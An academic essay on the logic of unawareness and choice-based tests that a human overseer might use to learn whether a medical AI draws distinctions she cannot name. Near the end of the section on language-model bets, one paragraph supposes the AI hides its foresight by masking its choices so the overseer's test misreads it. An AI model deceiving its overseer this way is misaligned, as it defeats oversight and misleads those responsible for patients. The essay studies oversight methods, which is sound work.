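Halpern and Rêgo treat the letter u in the doctor's model as a label for a concept that she lacks but thinks somebody else might have. They require that she not use the same label in all the states she considers possible. Given this requirement, she is aware of exactly those propositions that can be expressed in every state she considers possible.

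She may need several labels. Suppose she thinks that the oncologist is aware of something she is not, and that a geneticist is aware of something neither she nor the oncologist is. One label can't stand for both things, so a state that fits her belief must contain at least two.

The labels u and v are interchangeable. If we swap them throughout any model, in the languages, the truth values and the awareness lists, every sentence that was true at a state is still true there once u and v are swapped in the sentence too. The doctor is aware of neither u nor v, so nothing she explicitly knows mentions them, and the swap leaves her explicit knowledge unchanged.

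But changing whether u is *true* can affect what she knows. She might know that the oncologist knows some fact she can't conceive of, and if u is the only such fact, she would no longer know this if u became false. So she can have partial information about a concept she lacks. Halpern and Rêgo remark that an agent may eventually have enough of this information to describe the concept well enough to communicate about it, and that people then coin a name for it and add the name to their language. They leave the study of such changes to others.

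It isn't obvious when u stops being a mere label. Suppose the hospital's overseer learns that the AI responds to something near the edge of certain scans, then that this feature appears in about one patient in ten, and then that most of those patients relapse. At some point she has the concept q, or one close to it. Schipper defends the usual assumption that awareness has no degrees. On that assumption, the change happens all at once, even though she got the information gradually. The logic can describe her before and after the change, but it doesn't determine which piece of information caused it.

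### Objects instead of formulas

*Object-based unawareness* (Board and Chung, 2021) gives axioms for an alternative in which agents are unaware of objects. Each state has its own set of objects, and an agent is aware of a statement when she is aware of every object it mentions. Quantifiers range over the objects that exist at a state, so an agent can be unsure whether she is aware of all of them. "Something meows" mentions no particular object, so even an agent unaware of the cat can wonder whether it is true.

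In *Two models of unawareness*, Board, Chung and Schipper (2010) describe an agent who does not rule out that something has a certain property, even though she can't imagine what that thing would be. They point out that they could instead have made her believe that nothing has the property, or that something certainly does, and that none of the three choices is better than the others without a specific context. The formalism therefore gives an overseer no reason to expect or doubt that an AI has concepts the overseer lacks.

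Schipper identifies a drawback of this version, which is that its agents can be unaware of objects but not of properties. This matters for the hospital because the AI's scan pattern looks more like a property that some scans share than like an object. The overseer could get around this by counting patterns as objects and saying that there is a pattern the AI is aware of and she is not.

Board and Chung also show that such knowledge can affect what people do. An insurance customer who knows that the insurer has thought of contingencies she hasn't may turn down a good policy for fear that the insurer will exploit its wording. Courts often read ambiguous terms against the party that drafted them. In Board and Chung's model, this rule minimises the chance that she turns the policy down, although she never learns what the insurer has thought of.

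### The overseer's model with labels

In the hospital, the overseer has p (relapse) and r (the wish to stop treatment), and the AI has p and q (the scan pattern). In the repaired logic she can consider states like these, in all of which her own vocabulary is {p, r}:

| State | Language | AI's vocabulary | What the overseer is unaware of |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | {p, q, r} | {p, q} | a concept the AI has |
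| b | {p, r, u} | {p, u} | a concept the AI has |
| c | {p, r, u} | {p} | a concept the AI also lacks |
| d | {p, r} | {p} | nothing |

Each row stands for several states that differ in which propositions are true. State a is the true one. To the overseer, a and b differ only in a label. If her evidence rules out c and d, she explicitly knows that the AI is aware of something she is not. If she can't rule out d, she is unsure both of this and of whether she is aware of everything herself. In an ordinary awareness structure written in her vocabulary, she had only state d.

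We can now test the view on four claims she might make.

The overseer can state that the AI has a concept she lacks and, if her evidence is good enough, know it. But her evidence is weaker than the family doctor's evidence about the oncologist. The family doctor knows that oncologists trained for years in a subject she did not study, that they were tested by examiners who had the relevant concepts, and that an oncologist can often explain what he has noticed. The overseer may know only that the AI predicts relapse better than doctors do. The AI might do this by combining concepts that doctors already have, in which case it has no new concept. The logic can represent her knowledge once she has it, but she has to get it by ruling out such explanations.

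A modeler who claims "The AI lacks a concept I have" can name the concept, r, so even someone who thinks that modelers can attribute only concepts they can name can make this claim. Quantifiers only let her generalise from it to "there is something I am aware of and the AI is not".

The obvious translation of "There is something neither of us can conceive" is ∃x(¬A₁x ∧ ¬A₂x), but this is too weak. The variables range over compound formulas, and in state a neither party can conceive of "the scan shows the pattern and the patient wants to stop treatment", because she lacks the first half and the AI lacks the second. So the translation is true whenever each party has a concept the other lacks. She probably means that both vocabularies lack some *basic* concept, as in state c. She could say this by imagining a third agent who has every concept that either of them has, and claiming that this agent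 is unaware of something. Neither she nor the AI could give an example, so her evidence would have to be indirect.

"The AI is unaware of nothing" is false in the hospital example, and the modeler knows it, because the AI lacks r. Suppose engineers retrain the AI and it acquires r. She goes through her own concepts one by one and finds that the AI has them all. This establishes ∀x(A₁x → A₂x), that the AI is aware of everything *she* is aware of. She can check this universal claim because it covers only her own concepts.

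The claim "the AI is unaware of nothing", or ∀x A₂x, covers everything in the language of the true state, and the modeler does not know what that language contains. If it is {p, r}, the claim is true. If it is {p, r, u}, the claim is true if the AI has u and false if it doesn't. Her check gives the same result in all three cases. One concept that the AI lacks is enough to refute the claim, but she can't establish it by finding concepts that the AI has, however many she finds.

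The same difficulty affects the denial of the first claim, "the AI has no concept I lack". To check it, the modeler would have to go through the AI's whole vocabulary. She can do that for the bed-scheduling program, whose engineer chose every field, but not for a large trained network. She might learn that such a network has a concept she lacks, but she could hardly learn that it has none.

Walker's logic, as Schipper describes it, treats claims of full awareness more cautiously. It has no quantifiers, and "the agent is aware of everything" is a single unit whose truth an agent can only conjecture. Agents may be wrong about such statements even when the logic counts them as knowing them. This suits the overseer quite well, because she may have to act on a guess about whether the AI is fully aware, and that guess could be wrong.

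### Why past surprises matter

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, argue that experience can give an overseer some grounds for an opinion about everything there is to conceive of, even if nobody can survey it all. They start from a model of games in which a player may perceive only some of the ways the game could go. They prove that a player in this model can never believe she is unaware of anything. Her language describes only the game she perceives, so when she asks whether she has thought of everything, "everything" means everything in that game.

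Grant and Quiggin take this to show that the player needs a kind of reasoning that the model leaves out. In their definition, past experience supports a statement for a player if she believes it was true at some earlier time and does not believe it was ever false. A player who has discovered a new possibility knows that she was once unaware of something. They argue that she could never have known that she was unaware of nothing. Her experience therefore supports the statement "there is something I am unaware of". They compare this to an argument against scientific realism, which says that because successful theories have turned out to be false before, the success of a present theory does not show that it is true.

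They also argue that a player who believes every other player is unaware of something has some reason to think that she is unaware of something too.

The definition sets a low standard, since a single surprise is enough to meet it. It is also hard to see what could count against the conclusion, because nobody ever discovers that she had already thought of everything. The frequency of surprises is more informative, and Grant and Quiggin use something like it. Suppose a player has always noticed new possibilities at least n moves before they arose. When no more than n moves remain, they say, she may reasonably treat the rest of the game as a "small world", in which she is aware of everything that could affect the outcome. They accept that she may still be surprised. By the same reasoning, an overseer might trust her list of contingencies for a patient's next night in hospital but not for the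 next ten years.

This reasoning best supports the overseer's conclusion that *she* is unaware of something, since medicine has often surprised doctors, as AIDS did. It does not follow that the AI is aware of what she is missing, because in state c the AI lacks it too. Grant and Quiggin also argue from symmetry that, in general, if one party is aware of possibilities that the other has missed, the reverse is also true. In the trading example, the owner and the buyer could each suspect on these grounds that the other knows of something that would make the deal bad, and refuse to trade. The argument is plausible for two people with similar minds and different experience, but it fails for the bed-scheduling program, which lacks the concept of what patients want and has no concept that its overseer lacks.

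Induction is more useful against the claim that there is nothing the AI is unaware of. Suppose the hospital has used three versions of the AI, and each new version had a concept that the previous one lacked. Then the first two versions were each unaware of something, even if nobody could have said at the time what it was. The overseer would need a special reason to believe that the third version is different.

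## The view that choices reveal distinctions the modeler has not drawn

With quantifiers, the overseer of the medical AI can say that it has a concept she lacks, but she still needs evidence that it does. Economists usually infer what people have in mind from what they choose. If a traveller pays extra for a refundable ticket, she presumably thinks that something might stop her from going, and the travel agent can infer this without knowing what might stop her. Similarly, an AI's choices might show that it distinguishes cases its overseer treats as alike.

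### Bets on events the modeler can describe

Some choice-based tests lack this advantage. *Preference-Based Unawareness* defines awareness through *acts*, which are functions that assign a money prize to every state of an unawareness structure. An event E is *null* for an agent if, for any acts f, g and h, she is indifferent between "f if E happens, otherwise g" and "h if E happens, otherwise g". In other words, she does not care what she would receive if E happened. She is unaware of E when both E and its negation are null for her.

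Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, illustrates the test with someone who is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. She has three contracts to choose from:

- **Contract 1** makes the buyer liable for the lawsuit.
- **Contract 2** makes the seller liable.
- **Contract 3** makes the seller liable, but the buyer must compensate the seller if there is no lawsuit.

A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, but prefers 2 to 3 because she expects to pay the compensation. A buyer who is certain there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between 2 and 3, but prefers 2 to 1. A buyer who is indifferent among all three cannot just be giving the lawsuit probability zero, because she would have to give its absence probability zero as well. According to the test, she is unaware of the lawsuit.

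The overseer could write contracts like these for r, the patient's wish to stop treatment, to test for a human-only concept. She cannot write them for q, the scan pattern, because she can neither describe the pattern nor check afterwards whether it was there. If she made the payment depend on something she can describe, such as a blurred edge on the scan, she would instead be testing whether the AI is aware of blurred edges.

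Even when the modeler can describe the event, reading the fine print may make a buyer think of the lawsuit for the first time. *Preference-Based Unawareness* acknowledges that the experiments may be impossible to design if an observer does not know how offers affect awareness. Some experiments would also require the agent to become aware of an event and then unaware of it again. Schipper therefore suggests reading the model as a modeler's beliefs about what the agent would choose in various situations.

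### States derived from menus

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) starts from a different kind of choice, the choice between menus. A *menu* is a set of options from which somebody will later pick one. Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant now and does not know whether she will want salad or steak. If she knew, a restaurant that served both would be no better for her than one that served only the dish she was going to order. If she strictly prefers the restaurant that serves both to one that serves only salad and to one that serves only steak, she must think that she might want either dish.

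Kreps showed that someone whose preferences over menus meet some fairly weak conditions behaves as if she valued a menu x by the formula

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), where the maximum is over the options b in x.

The person values a menu by adding up what the best option on it would be worth to her in each state. These *subjective states* are possible rankings of the options. The modeler supplies only the options and works out the states from which menus the person prefers.

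Kreps's method has the drawback that different sets of states can fit the same preferences. In 2001, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, gave the example of someone who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. With three dishes, either of these sets of values produces that preference:

| Subjective state | Dishes 1, 2, 3 in the first version | Dishes 1, 2, 3 in the second version |
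|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

In the first version, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 respectively. In the second, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both versions rank larger menus higher, but they have no ranking of the dishes in common, since the first has ties in every state and the second has none. A modeler who sees only the diner's choices between menus therefore cannot tell which distinctions the diner draws.

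Dekel and colleagues solved this by including lotteries in the menus. For example, a coin toss between dishes 1 and 2 can be added to a menu that contains dish 1 and a coin toss between dishes 2 and 3. In the first version, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition. In the second, the addition raises its value from 4.5 to 5 because the new coin toss is the best item in state 2. The diner's willingness to pay for the addition therefore shows which version is right. More generally, they proved that the set of subjective states is essentially unique if the person ranks lotteries by expected utility in each state.

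This solves part of the overseer's problem, because she can derive from the AI's choices a state space fine enough for it, which she could not write down herself. But Dekel and colleagues remain agnostic about whether the person choosing really foresees the contingencies that the states represent or merely acts as if she does.

### Checking the menu against the later choice

Suppose the medical AI must decide on Monday which drugs the pharmacy will hold for a patient. On Tuesday, after a scan, it gives the patient one of them. Drug a is always worth 5 points. Drug b is worth 10 if the scan shows the pattern q, which has probability 0.3, and is worth 0 otherwise. If the pharmacy holds both, the AI can give b when the pattern appears and a when it does not:

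V({a, b}) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5

Drug a alone is worth 5 points, and drug b alone is worth 3. An AI that foresees the difference between patients will give up as many as 1.5 points to keep b available. The overseer has no name for what makes b better for some patients, but she can name the two drugs and see how many points the AI gives up. An AI that foresaw no difference between patients would expect 3 points from b every time and give up nothing to keep it.

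Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compare this first choice with the second. They state two conditions:

- If an agent would pay to add an option to a menu, it must sometimes pick that option from the menu.
- If an agent sometimes picks an option, and does so for a reason other than breaking a tie, it must have been willing to pay for it.

Given the usual assumptions about each kind of choice, they prove that both conditions hold exactly when a single set of subjective states explains both choices, in which case the agent correctly anticipates what it will want. If only the first condition is sure to hold, the agent may have anticipated on Monday only some of the states that govern its choices on Tuesday. An AI that pays nothing for b and then gives it to 30% of patients had not foreseen the state in which b is better.

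To rule out ties, Ahn and Sarver ask whether the choice stays the same after small changes to the options. For example, the overseer could add a tenth of a point to drug a. If the AI had been choosing b only because the two drugs seemed equally good, it would now stop choosing b.

| Pays for b on Monday | Gives b on Tuesday | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| yes | sometimes | it foresaw that b might be better |
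| no | sometimes | it had not foreseen this, or the drugs were tied |
| yes | never | it values having the option, or expected a case that did not arise |
| no | never | it draws no distinction that affects this choice |

The later choice also lets the overseer separate the probability of a benefit from its size, which she cannot do from the payment alone. Suppose another AI thinks that b is worth 12.5 with probability 0.2 and 0.625 otherwise. Like the first AI, it values b alone at 3 and both drugs together at 6.5, and it would rank every menu of a, b and lotteries between them in the same way. The overseer can't tell from these rankings whether an AI expects a small chance of a large benefit or a larger chance of a smaller one. If she sees the AI choose b for 30% of patients, and it anticipated its choices correctly, the probability is 0.3 and the gain over a is 5. If the AI paid nothing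 on Monday, she still learns that the overlooked state has probability 0.3, but she can't use this method to find the size of the gain.

The overseer can separate probability from benefit without waiting for Tuesday. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, lets the menu depend on an event that everybody can observe. In his example, a retailer who is unsure of tomorrow's demand writes a contract whose terms depend on an index of consumer confidence. The overseer could use the patient's age. Suppose the AI would give up 2 points to add b to a for an older patient and 1 point for a younger one. Suppose also that it would give up 3 points to add a to b for an older patient and 4 for a younger one.

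The first pair of payments implies that the state favouring b is twice as likely in older patients as in younger ones. The second implies that the state favouring a is three-quarters as likely in them. Both hold only if the probability of the state favouring b is 0.4 for older patients and 0.2 for younger ones. The overseer has found how common the AI expects the pattern to be in each group, although she still can't say what the pattern is. This assumes that age affects how likely each state is but not how much each drug is worth in that state.

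### People who paid for flexibility

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested Ahn and Sarver's conditions on 239 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants added pairs of three-digit numbers. A Low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct answers, a High contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a Flex contract offered both targets. Each participant worked one session of up to 15 minutes under each contract. They then chose repeatedly between pairs of contracts, with small side payments added to one or the other, and the computer picked one of these choices to apply in a final session.

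About half the participants answered carelessly, for example by turning down a side payment larger than any contract could earn them. Dean and McNeill dropped them and analysed the remaining 124. Of these, 35% would pay for Flex rather than either of the other contracts, compared with 17% if consistent rankings had been random. Across versions in which the low target was 15, 10 or 5 answers, 48% paid for flexibility at least once. Only 6% preferred fewer options.

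These payments matched how people worked. Among those who would pay for Flex over High, 37% had stopped at the low target when they worked under Flex, compared with 9% of the others. Among those who would pay for Flex over Low, 77% had reached the high target, compared with 42% of the others. The second condition also held fairly well. Among people who were not indifferent among the contracts, 96% of those who had used the low target and 83% of those who had used the high one were willing to pay for it.

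In a separate experiment, Dean and McNeill added uncertainty themselves by setting the high target at either 30 or 70 answers and telling participants which only after they had chosen a contract. Of the 61 who passed the attention checks, 41% paid for flexibility, compared with 23% when they knew the target would be 30 and 16% when they knew it would be 70. This is good evidence that uncertainty makes people want flexibility.

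In the main experiment, nobody had told participants that anything would vary between sessions, so their payments revealed a distinction that the experimenters had not introduced. The payments alone did not show what that distinction was. Dean and McNeill thought that participants were unsure how much effort the money would seem worth, but participants might instead have feared running out of time. The data count against the second explanation, because participants who had worked too slowly to reach 50 answers were less likely to pay for flexibility (17% against 39%).

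The experiment is a weaker test of whether the method can detect *unforeseen* contingencies. Participants stated their preferences after working under the contracts, so they could already have learned from any surprise. Dean and McNeill also observed only one session per person under each contract, which was too few to estimate how often any individual would choose each target, so they had to compare groups.

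### Why a foreseen benefit is not yet a concept

Suppose the medical AI lacks the concept q. It has learned from earlier patients that drug b turns out much better for three in ten of them, and it expects a laboratory to report on Tuesday which drug suits the patient. It would still give up 1.5 points on Monday, because it only needs to think that b may turn out to be better, without any idea of what would make it better. Dekel and colleagues had in mind this kind of agent, who knows that her picture of the world is incomplete and so thinks about how well off she might be and not about why.

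The AI may also expect a change in itself. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) notes that economists explain the value of flexibility either by uncertainty about future tastes or by information that will arrive before the choice. An AI that expects new instructions on Tuesday might pay the same amount for b as one that expects a scan.

An AI that does not pay may still have the concept q but not have applied it on Monday, like Inspector Gregory with the silent dog. What Ahn and Sarver call an unforeseen contingency can therefore result from inattention as well as unawareness.

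Some concepts do not affect these choices. If the pattern made b worth 4 instead of 10, the AI would always give a and would give up nothing to keep b available, however clearly it could recognise the pattern. Other concepts affect the choices in the same way, so the overseer cannot tell them apart. Suppose two different patterns, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, never occur together, and b is worth 10 with either. The overseer would find a single subjective state with probability 0.3. Adding a third drug that works for only one of the patterns would separate them, but she has no reason to think of that drug in particular. The number of subjective states she finds therefore need not match the number of concepts the AI has.

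She also has to describe the options, so she can offer only those she has words for, such as drug b. She cannot offer a treatment that only the AI can conceive of, or learn from its choices how much it would pay for one.

Finally, the AI might give b to 30% of patients at random. Ahn and Sarver's model attributes random choices to subjective states or to tie-breaking, so this AI could appear to be responding to something. The overseer can check this by looking at the patients' outcomes. If those who receive b do no better on it than other patients would have, she has no reason to think the AI is tracking anything relevant.

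### Bets and decisions from language models

Language models are convenient subjects because researchers can describe the options to them in words. No published study seems to have asked a model to choose among menus and then choose options from them, but researchers have elicited many bets and decisions from models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models about 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, bets at stated odds, and decisions with stated penalties for each kind of error. They then tested whether they could predict a model's answers to some questions from its answers to others, using a single hidden number for each case,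 which they interpret as a degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

This suggests that the choices of capable models are orderly enough to study. But every question about a case concerned a single event chosen by the experimenters, such as whether the patient has kidney disease. Allowing a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions, which is unsurprising when all the questions are about the same thing. We cannot infer from this result how many other distinctions the models draw.

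*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) poses choices that are even closer to Schipper's contracts. It presents the same decision as an insurance purchase, a bet or a contract, with amounts chosen to keep the break-even probability the same. If that probability is 25%, for example, a premium of 100 buys a payout of 400, and a stake of 100 brings a net win of 300. Each prompt describes the event in words, so an experimenter could not use this method to test for a concept that only the model has.

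Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, come closer to what the overseer needs. They asked language models for the probability that a patient has a condition and, separately, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contains all the information the model is using, the decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. They tested this by predicting the illness from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. Across four medical settings, the decisions did add information, though only a little for the strongest models.

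An overseer could adapt this test by replacing the stated probability with everything about the patient that she can express. She would predict from her own description which patients will do well on drug b, then check whether adding the AI's choices improves the prediction. If it does, the AI is separating patients whom her description treats as alike. This is better evidence than the payment on Monday, because it rules out an AI that merely expects b to be better sometimes. It still doesn't show that the AI has a new concept, because the AI may be using facts that she could have expressed but left out, or combining concepts that she has but would never have thought to combine.

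A menu test would also require fairly stable preferences, and language models do not always have them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose between the same two options presented in both orders. When one option was plainly better, the order never determined the choice. It determined 14% of choices when the options involved a trade-off, and 42% in the set of menus where they were closest in value. This is a problem for the overseer, who can find out that the AI would give up at most 1.5 points for drug b only by offering it trades close to 1.5 points, where it is nearly indifferent.

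The description of an option can matter as much as its position. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers from models' choices what they would pay for various features. Removing the positive wording from a description of club access halved the amount they would pay for it. Giving a model a persona that prefers expensive or cheap options also sharply changed what it would pay. Repeating the questions may not reduce these effects much. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) finds that the coherence of forecasts depends on the wording of the prompt, and that averaging several answers makes the forecasts only modestly more coherent.

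Language models are in one respect better subjects than people. Ahn and Sarver worry that an agent will learn about a contingency once it has occurred, which will change its preferences over menus during the experiment. Yamin and colleagues put their two questions to a model in separate contexts, so that neither answer could influence the other. An overseer could likewise present Monday's choice hundreds of times, each time to a copy that has not seen Tuesday's. This would let her estimate how often a single model makes each choice, which Dean and McNeill could not do for a single person. She could also compare copies that have read about a contingency with copies that have not.

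But she has no good way to make the choices matter to the model. Experiments on people usually pay participants, on the assumption that they want more money. Yamin and colleagues point out that it is hard to justify assuming any particular utility for a language model, or to give it a credible incentive in a simulation. A model may treat the points as fictional and answer with its estimate of what a sensible person would pay.

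The AI may also have a reason to mislead her. Suppose it recognises the pattern, foresees that b will be better for some patients, and wants to hide this from the overseer. If the pharmacy usually stocks both drugs anyway, the AI can decline to pay on Monday and still give b to the right patients on Tuesday. Ahn and Sarver would expect the same choices from an agent that had not foreseen that b would be better for some patients.

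## Whether any concept could be permanently beyond human reach

Suppose the overseer gets past these problems and finds good evidence that the medical AI sorts patients by something she has no concept of. She will probably assume that someone could eventually explain it to her, as someone could have explained AIDS to the doctor of fifty years earlier. Philosophers disagree about whether this is always possible. Some doubt that we could ever have grounds for crediting anyone with concepts we cannot interpret. Others think there may be concepts that no human could acquire.

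### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls a machine's concept "beyond us" may only mean that nobody has translated it yet. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes a person who has never seen snow and may be unable to conceive of snow falling. She can gain the ability if somebody shows her a snowfall and teaches her to think of it as one. Before that, snow was already *possibly* conceivable by her, though not *currently* conceivable.

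A concept may also take more time or effort to learn than a person can give. A comment on *The Plan 2025 Update* gives the example of methanol's freezing point, −98°C. A computer simulation of the molecules produces this number, but nobody can explain intuitively why it is not −96°C, because a diagram of the causes would need more arrows than anyone could follow. The AI's rule for recognising its scan pattern might be like this. A person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day could finish a rule of 10,000 lines in about three weeks, but a rule of a billion lines would take more than 5,000 years.

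The strongest claim is that no human being could grasp the concept, even with unlimited time and teaching. The claim needs some limit on which people it covers, because a surgeon in the distant future might be able to improve somebody's brain until she understood. Edward takes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who defends limits on human understanding, to mean people whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own.

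Some of these cases do not involve unawareness in the formal sense. If the billion-line rule mentions only brightness and position, the overseer already has every concept in it. The usual assumption is that awareness of a compound requires only awareness of its parts, so she counts as aware of the proposition that a scan satisfies the rule, even though she could never think it through. But if radiologists acquire a concept only after ten years of practice, she may lack it until she has practised too. A concept would stay outside her vocabulary permanently only if nobody could build it out of human concepts and no training could give it to her.

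### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that two groups might think so differently that neither could understand the other. He noticed that people who claim this usually explain the foreign way of thinking in their own language. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", but then used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

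Davidson ties concepts to languages, so that two speakers share a set of concepts if someone could translate between their languages. People with entirely different concepts would then speak a language that we could not translate at all, and he asks what reason we could have to call it a language. He thinks any evidence that we cannot interpret some noises is equally evidence that they are not speech, but he does not want to assume this. So he looks for a way to tell whether something is a language without relying on translation, and considers two suggestions: that a language *organises* the world or our experience, and that it *fits* them.

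We can only organise something by arranging the things in it. A person can organise a closet by arranging its shoes and shirts, but she would be confused if told to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. So if we say that alien speakers organise the world differently, we must already be able to identify the things they organise, and then we can start to translate.

As for fitting, sentences that fit all possible evidence are simply true. An alien set of concepts would therefore be one expressed in sentences that are largely true but that we cannot translate. Davidson replies that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he holds that a theory of truth for a foreign language must pair each of its sentences with a translation. A theory for German, for example, must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true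 if and only if snow is white.

Davidson then turns to languages that we can translate in part. An interpreter who hears somebody accept a sentence does not yet know what the sentence means or what the speaker believes, and she cannot work out either without the other. He argues that she can only start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar boat, he is probably using the word differently, not misperceiving the boat.

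If the medical AI labels a scan "abnormal" when every doctor would call it normal, the overseer can conclude either that the AI is wrong or that it means something else by "abnormal". Davidson holds that no principle or evidence could force her to choose one over the other.

He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own. He does not conclude that all speakers share one set of concepts, because he thinks that claim makes sense only if it also makes sense to say that their sets differ. This stronger conclusion, that the comparison is unintelligible, depends on his claim that we cannot separate truth from translation. A reader who rejects that claim can still accept that an interpreter needs a great deal of agreement before she can identify any difference.

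The argument does not count against the scan pattern q. Davidson accepts that one language may have a word for a set of things that no word in another language picks out, and that we can recognise this when both languages are about the same objects. The overseer and the AI can both tell the scans apart, so she can find out which ones have the pattern, even if she can think of no description that fits exactly those scans.

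Davidson also considers whether we could learn indirectly that a language is untranslatable for us. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If a Saturnian told us that she was translating Plutonian, we would start to wonder whether we had understood her.

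An overseer would be in this position if an AI she understood reported that a newer AI had a concept it could not put into English. She would be right to doubt the report, but she could test it by checking whether the older AI can predict which scans the newer one will single out. If it can and she cannot, the older AI has picked up on something she has missed, even if she never learns what it is.

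### A theorem about translation

Davidson's argument is about what an interpreter could have reason to say. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can *guarantee* that another agent's concepts are enough to express its own. Their agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a *latent*, written Λ, which is a variable that nobody observes directly but that explains what the agent does observe. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents. There are three conditions:

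- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** once an agent knows the value of its latent, X₁ gives it no further help in predicting X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that both their latents satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can then guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

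Suppose the hospital scans each patient on Monday and Tuesday. The pattern q appears in both scans or in neither, and each scan also has random specks. Let the AI be Alice, with q as its latent. Given q, Monday's specks don't help predict Tuesday's scan, so mediation holds. Either scan alone shows whether the patient has the pattern, so redundancy holds too.

Suppose Bob is a doctor who sorts patients into five types, and his types meet mediation. If only some patients of type 1 had the pattern, Bob would learn from Monday's scan whether a patient had it, and this would change his prediction for Tuesday. Mediation rules out such a change, so within each type, either every patient has the pattern or none does. Bob can therefore express q as, for example, "type 1 or type 4".

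The guarantee fails without redundancy. Suppose half of all patients have a certain disease, and each patient is scanned on Monday and again on Tuesday. Each scan shows a shadow in 90% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who do not. The AI's latent is whether the patient has the disease, and once that is known, the two scans are independent. Bob could instead use whether Monday's scan showed a shadow as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once he knows Monday's result, learning it again cannot help him predict Tuesday's. But he would still have a 10% chance of being wrong about the disease, so he cannot express the AI's concept with his own.

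Real cases rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. She can nearly always infer from the second batch which side was more common in the first. Her remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the unknown result of a fair toss. Anyone who knows the coin's bias can therefore infer which side was more common in the first batch with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

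Their main example of a scientific concept that should be an approximate natural latent is temperature. Any fairly large portion of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, portions that are far enough apart are nearly independent.

The theorem offers an overseer some comfort, but it requires that she and the AI agree on the observables, and they may disagree in just the cases that worry her. If she has never noticed the pattern, she does not expect a patient who has it on Monday to have it on Tuesday, so her predictions differ from the AI's. The theorem applies only once she can predict the scans as well as the AI can. Even then, some pairs of observables have no natural latent, and neither agent has a guarantee for those.

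The third limit is that someone can have enough information to compute a concept without grasping it. Bob could use all of Monday's scan, dot by dot, as his latent. The pattern q is a function of those dots, but he may have no idea which function, and it might take a billion lines to write down. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. The theorem therefore shows that, under its conditions, Bob has everything he needs to express the concept, but it does not rule out that learning the concept would take him too much work.

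### Nagel and McGinn on permanent limits

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel rejects the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. As Edward presents the argument, some adults have a permanent mental age of nine and will never conceive of some things that other adults can. Nagel then imagines people whose faculties are as far above his as his are above those of the first group. These people might be able to conceive of things that he never could.

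The opponents Nagel has in mind think that "something we could never conceive" makes no sense. Understanding the phrase requires general ideas, such as existence and truth, which they think apply only to the kinds of thing we can conceive. If they are right, an overseer could use the "something" in Halpern and Rêgo's logic to say that the AI is aware of something she has not thought of yet, but not that it is aware of something she could never think of.

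The nine-year-olds make this hard to believe. One of them could use the general idea of truth to say that there are truths people like her can never grasp, and she would be right even though she could not give an example.

Edward objects that Nagel has explained why it is natural to reject his opponents' thesis but has not answered the reasons they would give for it. He compares this to arguing against determinism merely by explaining why people find free will plausible.

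Edward imagines a child who knows the rules of chess watching a player resign. The adults explain that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show her on the board, but she cannot follow. Tests show that she will never be able to follow explanations this complicated, even though she has all the necessary concepts, including those of a king and a move. Superior beings might likewise state truths in our own vocabulary that we could never understand.

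Edward uses this example to defend Davidson, whom Nagel had accused of making reality depend on what we can conceive. Davidson can say that our language can express every truth without saying that we can understand them all. This is a fair defence, but the example does not show that any *concept* is out of reach. In the formal sense, the child is aware that there is a forced checkmate but cannot work through it.

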